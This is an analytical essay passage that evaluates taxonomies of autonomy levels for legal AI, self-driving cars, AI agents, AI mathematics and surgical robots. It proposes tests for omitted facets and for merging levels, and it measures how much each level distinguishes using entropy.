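Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*, give measures for both completeness and its converse, which they call soundness. (Eliot also uses the word "sound", but only as general praise.) They describe each object by a list of relevant terms and count how many of those terms match a class in the taxonomy:

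- completeness = terms that match at least one class ÷ all terms
- soundness = classes that match at least one term ÷ all classes

Their example is a small taxonomy of mugs with eight classes: three sizes, two materials and three drinks. A portable cup has four relevant terms, including its closable lid. The taxonomy has no class for lids, so if the other three terms match, completeness is 3/4, or 0.75. If the only objects are portable cups and none are ceramic, the ceramic class matches nothing and soundness is 7/8, or about 0.88.

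This version of completeness is stricter than the one defined over whole objects. A shop could still sort the portable cup by size, material and drink, so the cup has a place in the taxonomy even though its lid doesn't. For a level set, the two versions give the same result if each object has only one relevant term, such as how the driver and the system divide the work. Completeness is then the share of objects that have a level, and soundness is the share of levels that have an object.

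The same levels can get different soundness scores depending on what objects they classify. SAE International defines a feature as something that operates at one of Levels 1 to 5, so if the objects are features, Level 0 is empty by definition and soundness can't exceed 5/6. If the objects are stretches of driving, Level 0 contains every trip that a person drives without help. The lower score for features is therefore not a reason to remove Level 0.

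### Overshoot

Eliot warns that levels should not cover matters outside their scope, but his own levels arguably do. One of his examples of Level 1 is the spreadsheet, which performs no legal reasoning. A firm might well use one to add up its billable hours, a task he doubted was legal reasoning.

He could answer that Level 1 describes a task in which a lawyer does the reasoning with help from ordinary software, such as drafting a contract in a word processor. But this answer fails if the levels rate products, as he wants, because every spreadsheet program on the market would then be a Level 1 legal AI product.

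Level 4 has a similar weakness. Eliot suggests that its domains could be functional areas of legal practice, including case management, legal workflow and running a law office. A vendor whose program schedules meetings and sends invoices by itself could claim Level 4 in the "law office" domain. A careful reader would reject the claim, since Level 4 requires legal reasoning, but a narrower list of domains would have discouraged it.

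Even the driving standard seems to go beyond its own scope in one place. It covers only publicly accessible roads that serve all road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, yet it describes airport shuttles and people movers as Level 4 vehicles that have existed for decades. These run on enclosed courses with barriers to keep everyone else out. SAE International mentions them to make the fair point that Level 4 is much easier to achieve in simple conditions. But two people counting the world's Level 4 vehicles would get very different totals if only one of them included airport shuttles.

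### Empty levels and Eliot's Level 6

Eliot includes the superhuman Level 6 as a placeholder to give the set "a semblance of completeness". If a superhuman legal AI appeared and the scale stopped at Level 5, people would have to rate it the same as one that matched a good lawyer, or leave it unrated. He thinks it prudent to prepare for that possibility.

There is less need to prepare than it seems, because the top is the easiest place to add a level later. SAE International did this when it added full automation to the German levels it had borrowed. Eliot could have stopped at Level 5 and added Level 6 once a system belonged there. Systems already at Level 5 would then have had to be rechecked, but the other ratings would not have changed.

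A critic could also object that an empty level breaks the converse requirement. According to Eliot, only Levels 0 to 3 had members in 2020, so soundness is 4/7, or about 0.57.

However, this objection would also rule out useful levels. If a designer had to delete every empty level, Eliot's scale would have lost all three of its autonomous levels and could not have shown how far legal software was from autonomy. The driving standard would have lacked Level 5 when it first came out in 2014, because no car could then drive itself everywhere a person could.

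A scale should outlast the technology of its time, and taxonomy researchers allow for this. Nickerson and colleagues write that a taxonomy can classify future objects as well as existing ones, and that its gaps may show developers where to build something new. Kundisch and colleagues accept an empty category if it comes from theory, for example because people expect something that nobody has built yet, but they want designers to clearly identify empty categories. Eliot marks them in the status column of his table.

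A low soundness score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a level, not to delete it. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the cause may be an unnecessary class or a narrow selection of objects. They describe a 32-class taxonomy of uncertainties in software architecture that scored 0.97 for soundness, which corresponds to one unmatched class. Its author had tested it on the documentation of a single contact-tracing app, and another app might have provided a match.

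But if *O* includes every future system we can imagine, every level that doesn't contradict itself has a member, and the converse requirement rules out almost nothing. A more useful test for an empty level is whether people would recognize a member if one appeared.

Level 5 of SAE International's driving standard passes this test. Its benchmark is an ordinary human driver. Under the standard, a car that pulls over in a white-out snowstorm can still be Level 5, because a human driver couldn't manage those conditions either. A car that operates only in the United States can also be Level 5, if the reason is legal or commercial and not a limit on what the system can do.

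Eliot's Level 6 doesn't pass because he calls the extra ability that would separate it from Level 5 "ill-defined" and perhaps unknowable, and he offers no way to detect it. An empty category can still be useful as what Bailey, in his work on classification, calls an ideal type, an extreme that researchers use to measure how far real cases fall short. Level 6 can't serve that purpose because it isn't defined well enough to measure anything against.

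The lack of a definition matters more now that AI has achieved superhuman results in some domains. The levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues also end with a superhuman level, and in 2023 they had already placed chess programs and the protein-structure program AlphaFold at that level as examples of narrow AI.

Eliot's scale has a gap for systems that are superhuman in only one narrow area. A program that outperforms every tax lawyer but knows nothing about family law would be too narrow for Level 6, which Eliot describes as everything in Level 5 plus something more. On a strict reading, it would also be too capable for Level 4, because he ties Levels 4 and 5 to human intelligence. The program would therefore have no level, even though Eliot added Level 6 to make the set complete.

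SAE International avoids this kind of gap by treating the requirements for each level as minimums. If Eliot did the same, the tax program would be Level 4, but so would any program only as good as an ordinary tax lawyer. A firm would then need some other way to tell them apart.

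## Facets that a single scale leaves out

A set of levels can give every system in its scope a level and still be incomplete in the second sense that Nickerson and colleagues describe, because it leaves out a facet that matters. For example, if Eliot's Level 4 included both the superhuman tax program and an ordinary one, a law firm choosing between them couldn't tell from the level how well each one does the work.

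No level set can represent every facet. Legal software products also differ in price, programming language and menu color, and a scale that covered all of these differences would not save anyone time. A designer needs a way to tell which omissions are harmful.

### A test for harmful omissions

Leaving out a facet does harm if there are two systems that meet three conditions:

1. They share a level.
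2. They differ on the facet.
3. Because of that difference, people who use the scale for its intended purpose ought to treat them differently.

Omitting a facet is harmful if there are two objects that have the same level but differ on the facet, are alike in every other respect that matters, and call for different treatment given the scale's purpose. If the scale is for buyers, the two tax programs meet these conditions. Two programs that differ only in menu color do not, because they call for the same treatment.

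The answer can depend on what the levels are used for. Suppose two contract programs differ only in where they store client files, one on the law firm's computers and the other on the vendor's. A researcher who uses the levels to track progress in legal reasoning can ignore the difference, but a lawyer with a duty of confidentiality can't. Eliot wants one set of levels to serve buyers, lawyers and researchers, so he would have to run the test separately for each group.

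The test is very sensitive because a single pair of systems is enough to show harm. Before complicating a scale, a designer should also ask how common such pairs are and how much damage the confusion would do.

### How the driving levels merge two facets

SAE International acknowledges that its driving levels combine two facets "for simplicity". One is how the system and the person divide the work, and the other is the set of conditions in which the system works, called its operational design domain (ODD). SAE describes the two as "orthogonal", meaning that either can vary without the other. Adaptive cruise control, for example, has the same role whether its designers intend it for high speeds, low speeds or all speeds.

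Merging the division of work and the driving conditions into one scale loses nearly all the information about conditions. A driver and a system can divide the work in five ways, from the driver doing everything to the system doing everything, including the fallback. Even if conditions were classed only as limited or unlimited, there would be ten combinations. The standard has six levels because it uses that distinction only to separate Level 4 from Level 5. A system that could drive anywhere a person can, but needed a person for the fallback, would presumably be Level 3, the same as one that works only in freeway traffic jams.

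Comparisons between levels can also mislead, because a higher level does not always reflect a greater technical achievement. An airport shuttle on an enclosed course is Level 4. A Level 3 car on open roads has to deal with mixed traffic and bad weather, and SAE International states that it faces a significantly higher technological bar than the shuttle.

The omission also meets the test for harm. The enclosed shuttle and a driverless taxi on city streets can both be Level 4, but a city official deciding which safety checks to require should treat them differently because only the taxi will drive among pedestrians.

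SAE International's remedy is to state the ODD beside the level, a combination it calls a usage specification. This works for the shuttle and the taxi, but the ODD itself has several facets. The standard has no scale for any of them, so two manufacturers could describe similar conditions in ways that are hard to compare. A narrow ODD also doesn't necessarily indicate a weak system, because a manufacturer may restrict where a vehicle operates for reasons of revenue or risk, even if the technology could manage more.

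People can also drop or shorten the annotation. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a public guide from the US road safety regulator, reduces the conditions for Level 4 to "limited service areas" and uses the short label "When engaged, system drives, you ride." A passenger could reasonably conclude that location is the only limit, and be surprised when the car stops for heavy rain. Critics writing in Technology and Society want the public to know more about the circumstances in which different systems could affect their lives. They object that the driving levels point in one direction, with no consideration of whether the destination is desirable.

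### Capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues argue that most autonomy scales mix how much a company lets an AI agent do with how much the agent is able to do. People in organizations already keep the two apart. For example, an experienced engineer may be capable of approving a repair but still need a manager's signature.

Their framework has one scale for capability (C1 to C5) and another for permission (A1 to A5):

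| | Capability: what the agent can do | Permission: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return results when someone calls it | Perform a local task each time a person asks |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people take all the actions |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete tasks that people define | Carry out a workflow under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
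| 5 | Run whole operations, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Make decisions alone within policies that people have set |

Reviewers choose a permission level in four steps:

1. They assess the capability of the whole system, since several simple agents can do more together than any of them can alone.
2. The result sets a ceiling. A C3 system can go no higher than A3.
3. They consider the potential impact, whether people can undo the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable.
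4. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

Two scales of five levels make 25 pairs, and the ceiling allows 15 of them.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs with less autonomy than their capability allows. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is C4 because it can break a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and carry them out. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Its conclusions are hard to check against an independent record, and installing wrongly sized equipment in a well can't be undone.

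Rating the technology's capability separately from what it is allowed to do lets the company change the second without rating the first again. The data system could also run at A2, with people making every repair, and move up to A3 as the company gained confidence. On a single scale, a move from A3 to A2 would look as if the software had become less capable.

The permission scale still merges several facets. As the level rises, people supervise less, the agent's work covers more of the organization, and its actions become harder to reverse. These don't have to change together. A spam filter resembles A5 because it moves messages to a junk folder with nobody watching. But it also resembles A1, because it affects one person's mail and its mistakes are easy to reverse.

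Systems at the same level can also differ. At A3, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some other safeguard. One A3 agent might wait for approval before doing something permanent, while another makes reversible changes without asking. A manager deciding how many supervisors to hire would need to know which kind of agent the supervisors would oversee.

### Autonomy, agency and performance

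Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, to avoid the question of whether software can have one. An agent's tools affect its agency because they limit which intentions it can carry out.

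In their example, an agent that can use a calculator but can't browse the web has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, processing many calculations unsupervised. Another agent might have many tools but stop regularly to ask for feedback, which gives it more agency and less autonomy. Someone worried about damage would want to limit the second agent's tools, whereas the main worry with the first might be that nobody notices its errors.

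"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These levels measure only autonomy, which the paper treats as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability and environment.

This conflicts with the ceiling that Zheng and colleagues impose. If reviewers rated the calculator agent C1 because it only returns results, they couldn't place it above A1, where a person has to start every task. Yet it already runs unattended, apparently without much danger. A thermostat has even less capability, and it turns on the heating without anyone approving each decision. The ceiling makes sense for broad or risky work, but a simple system can safely have a lot of autonomy if its task is narrow enough. Task breadth is therefore another facet, which the ceiling doesn't account for.

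Performance is also separate from autonomy. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page on uncrewed vehicles, describes a framework called Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential, in which a robot that operates without help has the same autonomy level whether it completes its mission or fails completely. This is consistent if the scale measures only independence, though it may seem odd to a buyer. The buyer needs a second number for how well the robot works, as the law firm did with its two tax programs.

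### Autonomy and novelty in AI mathematics

AI systems can now produce mathematical proofs without human help, but such a proof may still be trivial. *The Agentic Researcher* and a Google DeepMind team took different approaches to this problem in 2026.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, uses a scale based on autonomy alone. At the highest level, Level 4, the researcher brings an idea and a plan, and the agent formalizes the mathematics, runs experiments and analyzes the results. The researcher must still check that the work is correct and original and decide what deserves publication. A reader who knows only that a result came from Level 4 research can't tell whether it is new.

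In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose two axes instead of one. The first has three categories of autonomy: primarily human, human-AI collaboration and essentially autonomous. The second has five levels of novelty, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough. They modeled the scheme on the driving levels and wanted to reduce misinformation about AI mathematics, which spreads easily because only a few experts can judge most results. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the proposal followed extensive discussions with mathematicians.

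Their own results show why the second axis is needed. They ran their research agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it autonomously solved four that were listed as open. The team rated the novelty of three solutions as negligible and the fourth as minor, since most of the problems were quite elementary. They excluded another problem, from 1980, because it was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for Chinese high school students. Aletheia also calculated a family of constants called eigenweights without human intervention, and the team rates the resulting paper as publication-grade. On an autonomy-only scale, the eigenweights and the elementary solutions would share the top level, and a newspaper reader might think them equally important.

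The novelty axis also combines two facets, because its upper levels reflect significance as well as novelty. A result can be entirely new and interest no one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists novelty, significance, human contribution and fidelity to the intended mathematics as separate matters that each need their own evidence. Fidelity is on the list because a computer-checked proof establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one the mathematicians meant.

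### Schemes with many facets

Some researchers give each system a profile, which is a separate rating on every facet. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, use eight facets in four groups:

- System design: how little of the system's behavior its designers spell out, and how well it adapts to uncertainty and change.
- Functionality: how many kinds of task it can do, and how complex they are.
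- Operating environment: how varied the surroundings are, and how quickly they change.
- Independence: how far it can work without human intervention, and without constant human monitoring.

A user rates the system from 0 to 5 on each facet using an online worksheet, which plots the ratings on a chart with eight spokes. There are 6⁸, or 1,679,616, possible combinations of ratings.

Separating intervention from monitoring shows what finer facets can add. A driver using a Level 2 highway feature may go an hour without touching the controls but has to watch the road the whole time. A scale that merged the two would make the system look either more independent than it is, because the driver didn't intervene, or less independent, because the driver could never look away.

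Porter and colleagues also argue that single scales can hide risk. People may assume a system at Level 1 or 2 is safe because its level is low, even if it learned most of its behavior from data and works in surroundings that change quickly. Both of these can make it harder for an operator to keep the system safe.

Porter and colleagues compare their scheme with one that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published in 2025. That scheme rates AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of autonomy, efficacy (how much effect the agent has on the world), goal complexity and generality, which makes 1,296 combinations. Porter and colleagues object that the scheme puts freedom from intervention and freedom from oversight into one facet, and that it ignores how complex a physical environment is.

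A critic could make the same kind of objection to the eight facets, which include neither permission nor reversibility. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of how agent-like a system is, alongside environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behavior, and temporal coherence (roughly, the ability to stay consistent over time). Its dimensions also leave out permission and reversibility. Any facet can be split further, so a scheme can be complete only relative to a purpose, and a longer list isn't necessarily closer to complete.

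### Four remedies and their costs

A designer who finds a harmful omission has at least four ways to fix it:

| Remedy | Example | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add levels | A Level 2+ for cars that turn at intersections | People still need only one label | The number of levels can multiply |
| Add a second scale | Capability and permission | Each facet can change independently | People may quote only the more flattering number |
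| Use a profile | The eight-spoke chart | Very different systems no longer look alike | It is hard to remember or to write into a law |
| Add an annotation | A driving level with its ODD | The existing levels stay the same | People may leave it out |

Suppose a designer wants to represent three facets, such as human role, operating conditions and reversibility, with five values each. A single scale that distinguished every combination would need 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 levels, while three separate scales would need only 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 definitions. If the single scale had only five levels, each would have to cover an average of 25 combinations. Adding a fourth facet with five values would raise the 125 levels to 625 and the 15 definitions to 20.

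Separate scales are therefore much less work for the designer, but the reader has to handle three numbers instead of one.

Adding levels can still be the best choice if only one or two combinations cause problems. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes a new level for cars that handle steering and speed under a driver's supervision and can also change their route at intersections or interchanges. These cars are classed as Level 2, as are cars that only follow a highway lane. The post argues that regulators should treat the route-changing cars like Level 3 cars, because they are already on the roads and hurting people. One new level would be enough to separate the two groups. However, Porter and colleagues report that the car industry already uses "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get around regulatory uncertainty over Level 3, so a formal definition would have to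 compete with the informal ones.

### Turning a profile back into one label

A designer can rate several facets and then combine the ratings into one level. An early attempt at this was ALFUS, a framework for uncrewed vehicles produced for the US standards institute NIST in 2005. It has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from a human operator.

RoboticLab lists five problems with applying ALFUS. There is no agreed way to break a mission into tasks, and nobody can test every possible mission. Some tasks count toward more than one axis, so a robot that crosses rubble to find a survivor might get credit for the rubble twice, as a difficult mission and as a difficult environment. The scoring scales aren't standardized, so companies can score their own robots generously. ALFUS provides no tool for combining the scores into a final level.

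Even if everyone agreed on the scores, it would still be hard to combine them into a single ranking. Suppose one robot scores 9, 3 and 3 on the three axes, and another scores 5 on all of them. Their averages are equal, but the first robot ranks higher if the designer compares their highest scores, and the second ranks higher if the designer compares their lowest. The designer has to choose a rule, and there may be no rule that puts systems in a meaningful order across several facets.

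*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the risk of AI agents on twelve facets, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and how many people a failure could affect. It scores each facet from 1 to 3, then places the agent in a low, medium or high risk tier. A score of 3 on any facet puts the agent in the high tier, so low scores on other facets can't hide a serious risk. An agent that scores 3 on reversibility because its actions are irreversible, and 1 on the other eleven facets, has an average score of only about 1.17.

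The framework also uses the average to separate low from medium risk, but under its published rules this has no effect. An agent is low risk if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5, and the first condition guarantees the second. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, but an average that high requires at least one score of 2 or more. Apart from a separate rule about autonomy levels, the highest score alone determines the tier.

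This puts almost every combination of scores in the high tier. Of the 3¹², or 531,441, possible combinations, one is low risk, 4,095 are medium and 527,345 are high. Real agents won't be spread evenly across them, but a company could still find nearly all of its agents in the high tier. The label would then be a cautious guide to which agents need strict controls, but of little use for deciding which to review first.

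### Whether to compress facets at all

Christopher Miller, who designs systems that let people delegate tasks to automation, has a more basic objection to levels. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005), he calls a set of levels a "convenient parsing" of the many ways in which people and machines can interact. He uses three dimensions of his own and illustrates them with a subordinate who books travel. The subordinate has more autonomy if the boss can say "Get me to LAX on Monday" without specifying the airline and hotel, if the bookings don't need approval, or if the spending limit is $5,000 rather than $100.

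These dimensions can also vary within a single job. Miller gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that must take off, fly to a target, photograph it and finish the mission. The operator might want to approve the takeoff plan, give the automation full authority over the flight, and accept only recommendations about the photograph. With Miller's seven degrees of authority, from full to none, there are 7⁴, or 2,401, ways to assign authority across the four tasks. The operator couldn't tell from a single level for the whole mission which decisions to expect.

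*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarizes a 2018 paper by Miller on the risks of discretization, or dividing something complex into separate categories. Miller conceded that levels can distill some causal relationships between features of automation and human performance, but argued that they leave out details designers need to plan the interaction. Miller wanted designers to consider how people and machines negotiate who does what, and the shared understanding this requires. In the same debate, John Lee suggested that several perspectives may work better than refining the single one of "who does what", according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

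This objection partly applies to a profile too. Porter and colleagues say each of their facets is probably best seen as continuous, but they divide each one into six levels to make the framework easier to apply.

The main reply to Miller is that many people need a short label. SAE International calls its levels a "useful short-hand that saves considerable time and effort". Someone who rents an unfamiliar car has a few minutes to learn what to do and probably won't read a description of every task and condition. Legislators also need a cutoff that police and courts can apply.

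The objection and the reply concern different users. An engineer designing the handover between a car and its driver needs the details that a level leaves out, but a passenger mostly doesn't. Kaber makes a similar distinction between stages of development. He recommends levels for early decisions about which tasks people and machines could each perform, and Miller's approach for later, when designers test a system and people begin to use it.

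A designer can therefore keep the full ratings on record for engineers and regulators, and put on the label only the facets whose omission would harm its readers. The airport shuttle might be labeled "Level 4, enclosed course" and the city taxi "Level 4, city streets, no snow".

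## Occam's razor and the number of levels

Designers have to choose the number of levels separately from the facets. A scale based only on human involvement, for example, could have two levels or twenty. Eliot applies Occam's razor, which favors the simpler of two sets, such as ten levels over twenty, if everything else is equal. He warns that designers who forget this condition can slip into a "race to the bottom", removing levels without noticing that the set has lost something valuable.

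Read strictly, though, the condition almost never holds. Merging two levels always loses some information, because the new label doesn't show which of the old levels a system was at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* quotes a similar complaint from the biologist Kent Holsinger, who wrote that competing hypotheses rarely explain a phenomenon equally well, so the razor is of little use. A designer has to decide which losses matter, and that depends on why they want fewer levels.

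### What simplicity means for a tool

Philosophers distinguish parsimony (postulating few kinds of thing) from elegance (having few and concise principles). Improving one often worsens the other. For example, astronomers postulated Neptune before anyone had observed it. This added a planet to their theory but let them explain the orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics.

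In a level set, parsimony means having few levels, and elegance means having short rules for assigning them. Suppose a scale has one level for legal software that needs a lawyer and another for software that doesn't. A vendor then submits a program that drafts leases alone but needs help with wills. The designer could add a rule that a program is independent if it does most of its tasks alone, but would then need another rule for counting tasks. A third level, for programs that work alone in some areas of law, would make both rules unnecessary. Eliot's example of twenty levels versus ten compares only the number of levels, so it doesn't account for the simplicity of the rules.

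The hard question about the razor in science is why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, points out that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but that this doesn't show simplicity has any bearing on truth. A level set avoids this problem because it isn't a hypothesis. Nobody could discover that driving really has six levels. Nickerson and colleagues write that taxonomies have no truth value, so they look for useful ones. Ease of understanding is therefore a good reason to prefer a short scale.

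However, it is a good reason only where people have to understand the scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sober has also argued that parsimony may be reasonable in two contexts for unrelated reasons. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) considered four accounts of why parsimony helps in empirical science and found that none carries over naturally to the two philosophical debates he examined. Keeping a set of levels small also needs its own justification, which varies with the user. A passenger who has to remember the levels benefits from having few of them, but an engineer who stores ratings in a database could use two hundred without much trouble.

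Sober also distinguishes a razor of silence, which leaves a claim out, from a razor of denial, which rejects it. Merging two levels uses the razor of silence, because the designer hasn't said that the systems in them are alike. Readers may still take the merger as denial and supervise all those systems in the same way. Whether that does harm depends on what they would have done with the finer levels.

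### A test for merging levels

This suggests a practical version of the razor, in which designers merge two neighboring levels if no user of the scale would act differently depending on which of the two a system was at.

Here is how it might work for software that reviews contracts, with two users of the scale:

| Level | What the software does | What the supervising lawyer does | What the office manager does |
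|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds clauses on request | Writes all the edits | Books a lawyer for the whole review |
| 2 | Suggests edits one at a time | Approves every edit | Books a lawyer for the whole review |
| 3 | Edits the whole contract, then waits | Approves every edit | Books a lawyer for an hour at the end |
| 4 | Edits and sends the contract, flagging unusual clauses | Handles flagged clauses | Keeps a lawyer on call |
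| 5 | Does the same and files a copy | Handles flagged clauses | Keeps a lawyer on call |

The lawyer's work changes between Levels 1 and 2 and between Levels 3 and 4. The manager's work changes between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4. Nobody does anything different at Level 5 than at Level 4, so the designer should merge the two, even though anyone could tell them apart.

In general, let *B*₁ be the set of boundaries at which the first user's actions change, *B*₂ the same for the second user, and so on. The smallest number of levels that serves everyone is

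*n* = 1 + |*B*₁ ∪ *B*₂ ∪ …|

The lawyer and the manager would each need three levels, but a scale that serves both needs four, because they share only one of their two boundaries. So a scale that serves many groups tends to have more levels than one that serves a single group.

The merge test also makes the sufficiency of reason criterion more definite. Eliot calls this criterion "Leibniz-like", after the philosopher who held that everything has a reason, but he doesn't say what makes the reason for a level adequate. Under the test, the designer has to name at least one user for each boundary and say what that user does differently on either side of it. Saying that some products are more advanced than others wouldn't be enough.

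The test is less reliable if the designer merges levels that call for nearly the same action. For example, lawyers might spend 60 minutes checking a contract at one level, 50 at the next, then 40, 30 and 20. Each level differs only slightly from the next, but merging them all would put 60-minute and 20-minute checks at the same level. Before accepting a merged level, the designer should compare the highest and lowest levels it would combine.

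Merging levels can go too far. *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems* defines four levels by when a system needs input from its user: always, from time to time, only up to some point, or never. The paper acknowledges that "from time to time" covers both a system that needs input every two minutes and one that needs it every million minutes, or about 1.9 years. Someone deciding how many operators to hire would treat these systems very differently. The paper suggests also recording the share of time steps without user input, which is 0.5 for the first system and 0.999999 for the second. A designer could then add a boundary at the point where one operator can look after several systems.

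### Eliot's route to seven levels

Eliot builds his scale up from two levels and writes that working from the top down should give the same result. He calls each method a helpful check on the other, but he uses only the first. The merge test can serve as the missing check. The table below lists his steps in order and what a law firm might do differently because of each addition.

| Addition | Running total | Eliot's reason | What a law firm might do differently |
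|---|---|---|---|
| No legal reasoning and some legal reasoning | 2 | Any scale needs at least these | Check the software's reasoning, if it does any |
| Full legal reasoning | 3 | A complete set has a top | Stop assigning a lawyer |
| Superhuman reasoning | 4 | AI may surpass people | Unclear |
| Everyday automation, separate from autonomy | 5 | People confuse the two | Decide whether a lawyer must take part |
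| Simple and advanced automation | 6 | Not all automation is alike | Check the conclusions of advanced tools |
| Autonomy within a legal domain | 7 | Autonomy may be less than full | Check that each matter falls within the domain |
| Semi-autonomous systems | 8 | There is a gray area below autonomy | Unclear |

These steps produce eight levels, but the finished scale has seven. The missing one is "autonomy at some level", which Eliot includes when he separates automation from autonomy and then never mentions again. Presumably the domain level replaced it. The change does no harm, but Eliot doesn't explain it.

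Eliot says a complete set of levels should have a top level, but "no legal reasoning" and "some legal reasoning" already cover every system. A better argument for a top level is that a firm can stop assigning a lawyer once software can do the whole job.

He splits everyday automation in two because he thinks it would be "unruly" to treat it all as the same. That reason would justify splitting any level, since no two products are exactly alike. The split still passes the merge test, because a lawyer has to check a predicted case outcome, whereas a word processor produces no legal conclusions to check.

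The boundary between Levels 0 and 1 is harder to defend. A lawyer does all of the legal reasoning at both levels, whether the office works on paper or in a word processor. Eliot would allow a calculator or a fax machine at Level 0 and doubts that many people will argue about where the level ends. A firm choosing legal AI wouldn't need this boundary, but it would be necessary for a researcher studying how quickly law offices adopt computers.

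The semi-autonomous Level 3 has the weakest case. Eliot added it to cover a gray area, despite the objection that a "slippery middle ground" invites misuse. But almost every boundary has a gray area, and adding a level in the middle replaces one uncertain boundary with two. To be justified, the new level would also have to change what somebody does. A lawyer has to take part at both Level 2 and Level 3, since both fall short of autonomy, and Eliot doesn't describe any difference in the lawyer's role. He could fix this by borrowing from the driving standard, so that at Level 3 the software would do the whole task and the lawyer would step in only when prompted.

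Without that fix, a law firm could manage with four levels: software that draws no legal conclusions, software whose conclusions a lawyer must check, software that works alone in some areas of law, and software that works alone in all of them. A superhuman level could be left out until someone can say how it would change what a firm does. Eliot also wants the scale to serve researchers, who may need more boundaries, but he would have to show which of those they would use.

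### Measuring how much the levels distinguish

The merge test requires a list of users and actions. A designer can get a rougher idea of how much people learn from a scale by counting the systems at each level. If almost every system is at the same level, finding out the level of a particular one adds little. The usual measure of this is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of systems at level *i*, and an empty level adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy is highest when the systems are spread evenly across the levels, and it then equals log₂ *n* bits for *n* levels. Twenty evenly filled levels give 4.32 bits and ten give 3.32, so if Eliot's designer merged the twenty levels in pairs, the scale would lose exactly one bit.

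Real systems are rarely spread so evenly across levels. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. It rated each one on a scale based partly on the medical levels from Yang and colleagues that Eliot cites, leaving out Level 0 because it covers devices with no robotic equipment.

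| Level | How the robot works | Robots | Share | Bits learned from this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 86% | 0.22 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions that the surgeon selects | 4 | 8% | 3.61 |
| 3 | Proposes plans for the patient and carries out the one the surgeon approves | 3 | 6% | 4.03 |
| 4 | Chooses the best plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 0 | 0% | – |
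| 5 | Plans and operates without needing approval | 0 | 0% | – |

The last column is −log₂ *pᵢ*, the information a person gains from learning that a robot is at that level. Its average over all 49 robots is the entropy, 0.73 bits. Five evenly filled levels would give 2.32 bits. Learning a robot's level therefore gives a hospital less information, on average, than asking a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

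This figure depends on which robots are included and who rates them. Lee and colleagues found only Level 1 robots in neurosurgery, so entropy for that specialty is zero. They excluded radiation machines because these don't require an incision, but *Surgery 4.0* lists brain radiosurgery as an example of high autonomy. Lee and colleagues also put a robot that mills bone for joint implants at Level 3, whereas *Surgery 4.0* describes this kind of milling as level 4. Moving that robot up a level would raise the entropy to 0.79 bits.

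Higher entropy doesn't necessarily make a scale better. If Lee and colleagues had divided the 42 Level 1 robots into two equal groups by alphabetical order, entropy would have risen from 0.73 to 1.59 bits without making the scale more useful to surgeons. Low entropy is a reason to check whether a scale's levels are in the wrong places, but it can't show where they should go.

### When to keep a rare level

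The surgeon's job is different at Levels 2 and 3 of the surgical scale. A surgeon using a Level 2 robot supplies the information it needs for the task, while a surgeon using a Level 3 robot has to judge a plan the robot generated. Someone trained only to give instructions might not be good at spotting a bad plan. This is a reason to keep the levels separate, even though they contain only seven robots between them and merging them would reduce entropy by just 0.14 bits, from 0.73 to 0.59.

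Entropy weights each level by how common it is, without accounting for the harm a mistake would do. A simple estimate of the harm from merging levels is *p* × *c*, where *p* is the share of systems that people would then treat wrongly and *c* is the average harm each time. If a merger gave 1% of robots too little supervision and each error did 1,000 units of harm, the average harm would be 10 units per robot. If another merger gave 40% of robots slightly too much supervision and each error did 1 unit of harm, the average would be only 0.4. Keeping the rare level separate would therefore prevent 25 times as much harm as keeping the common one separate.

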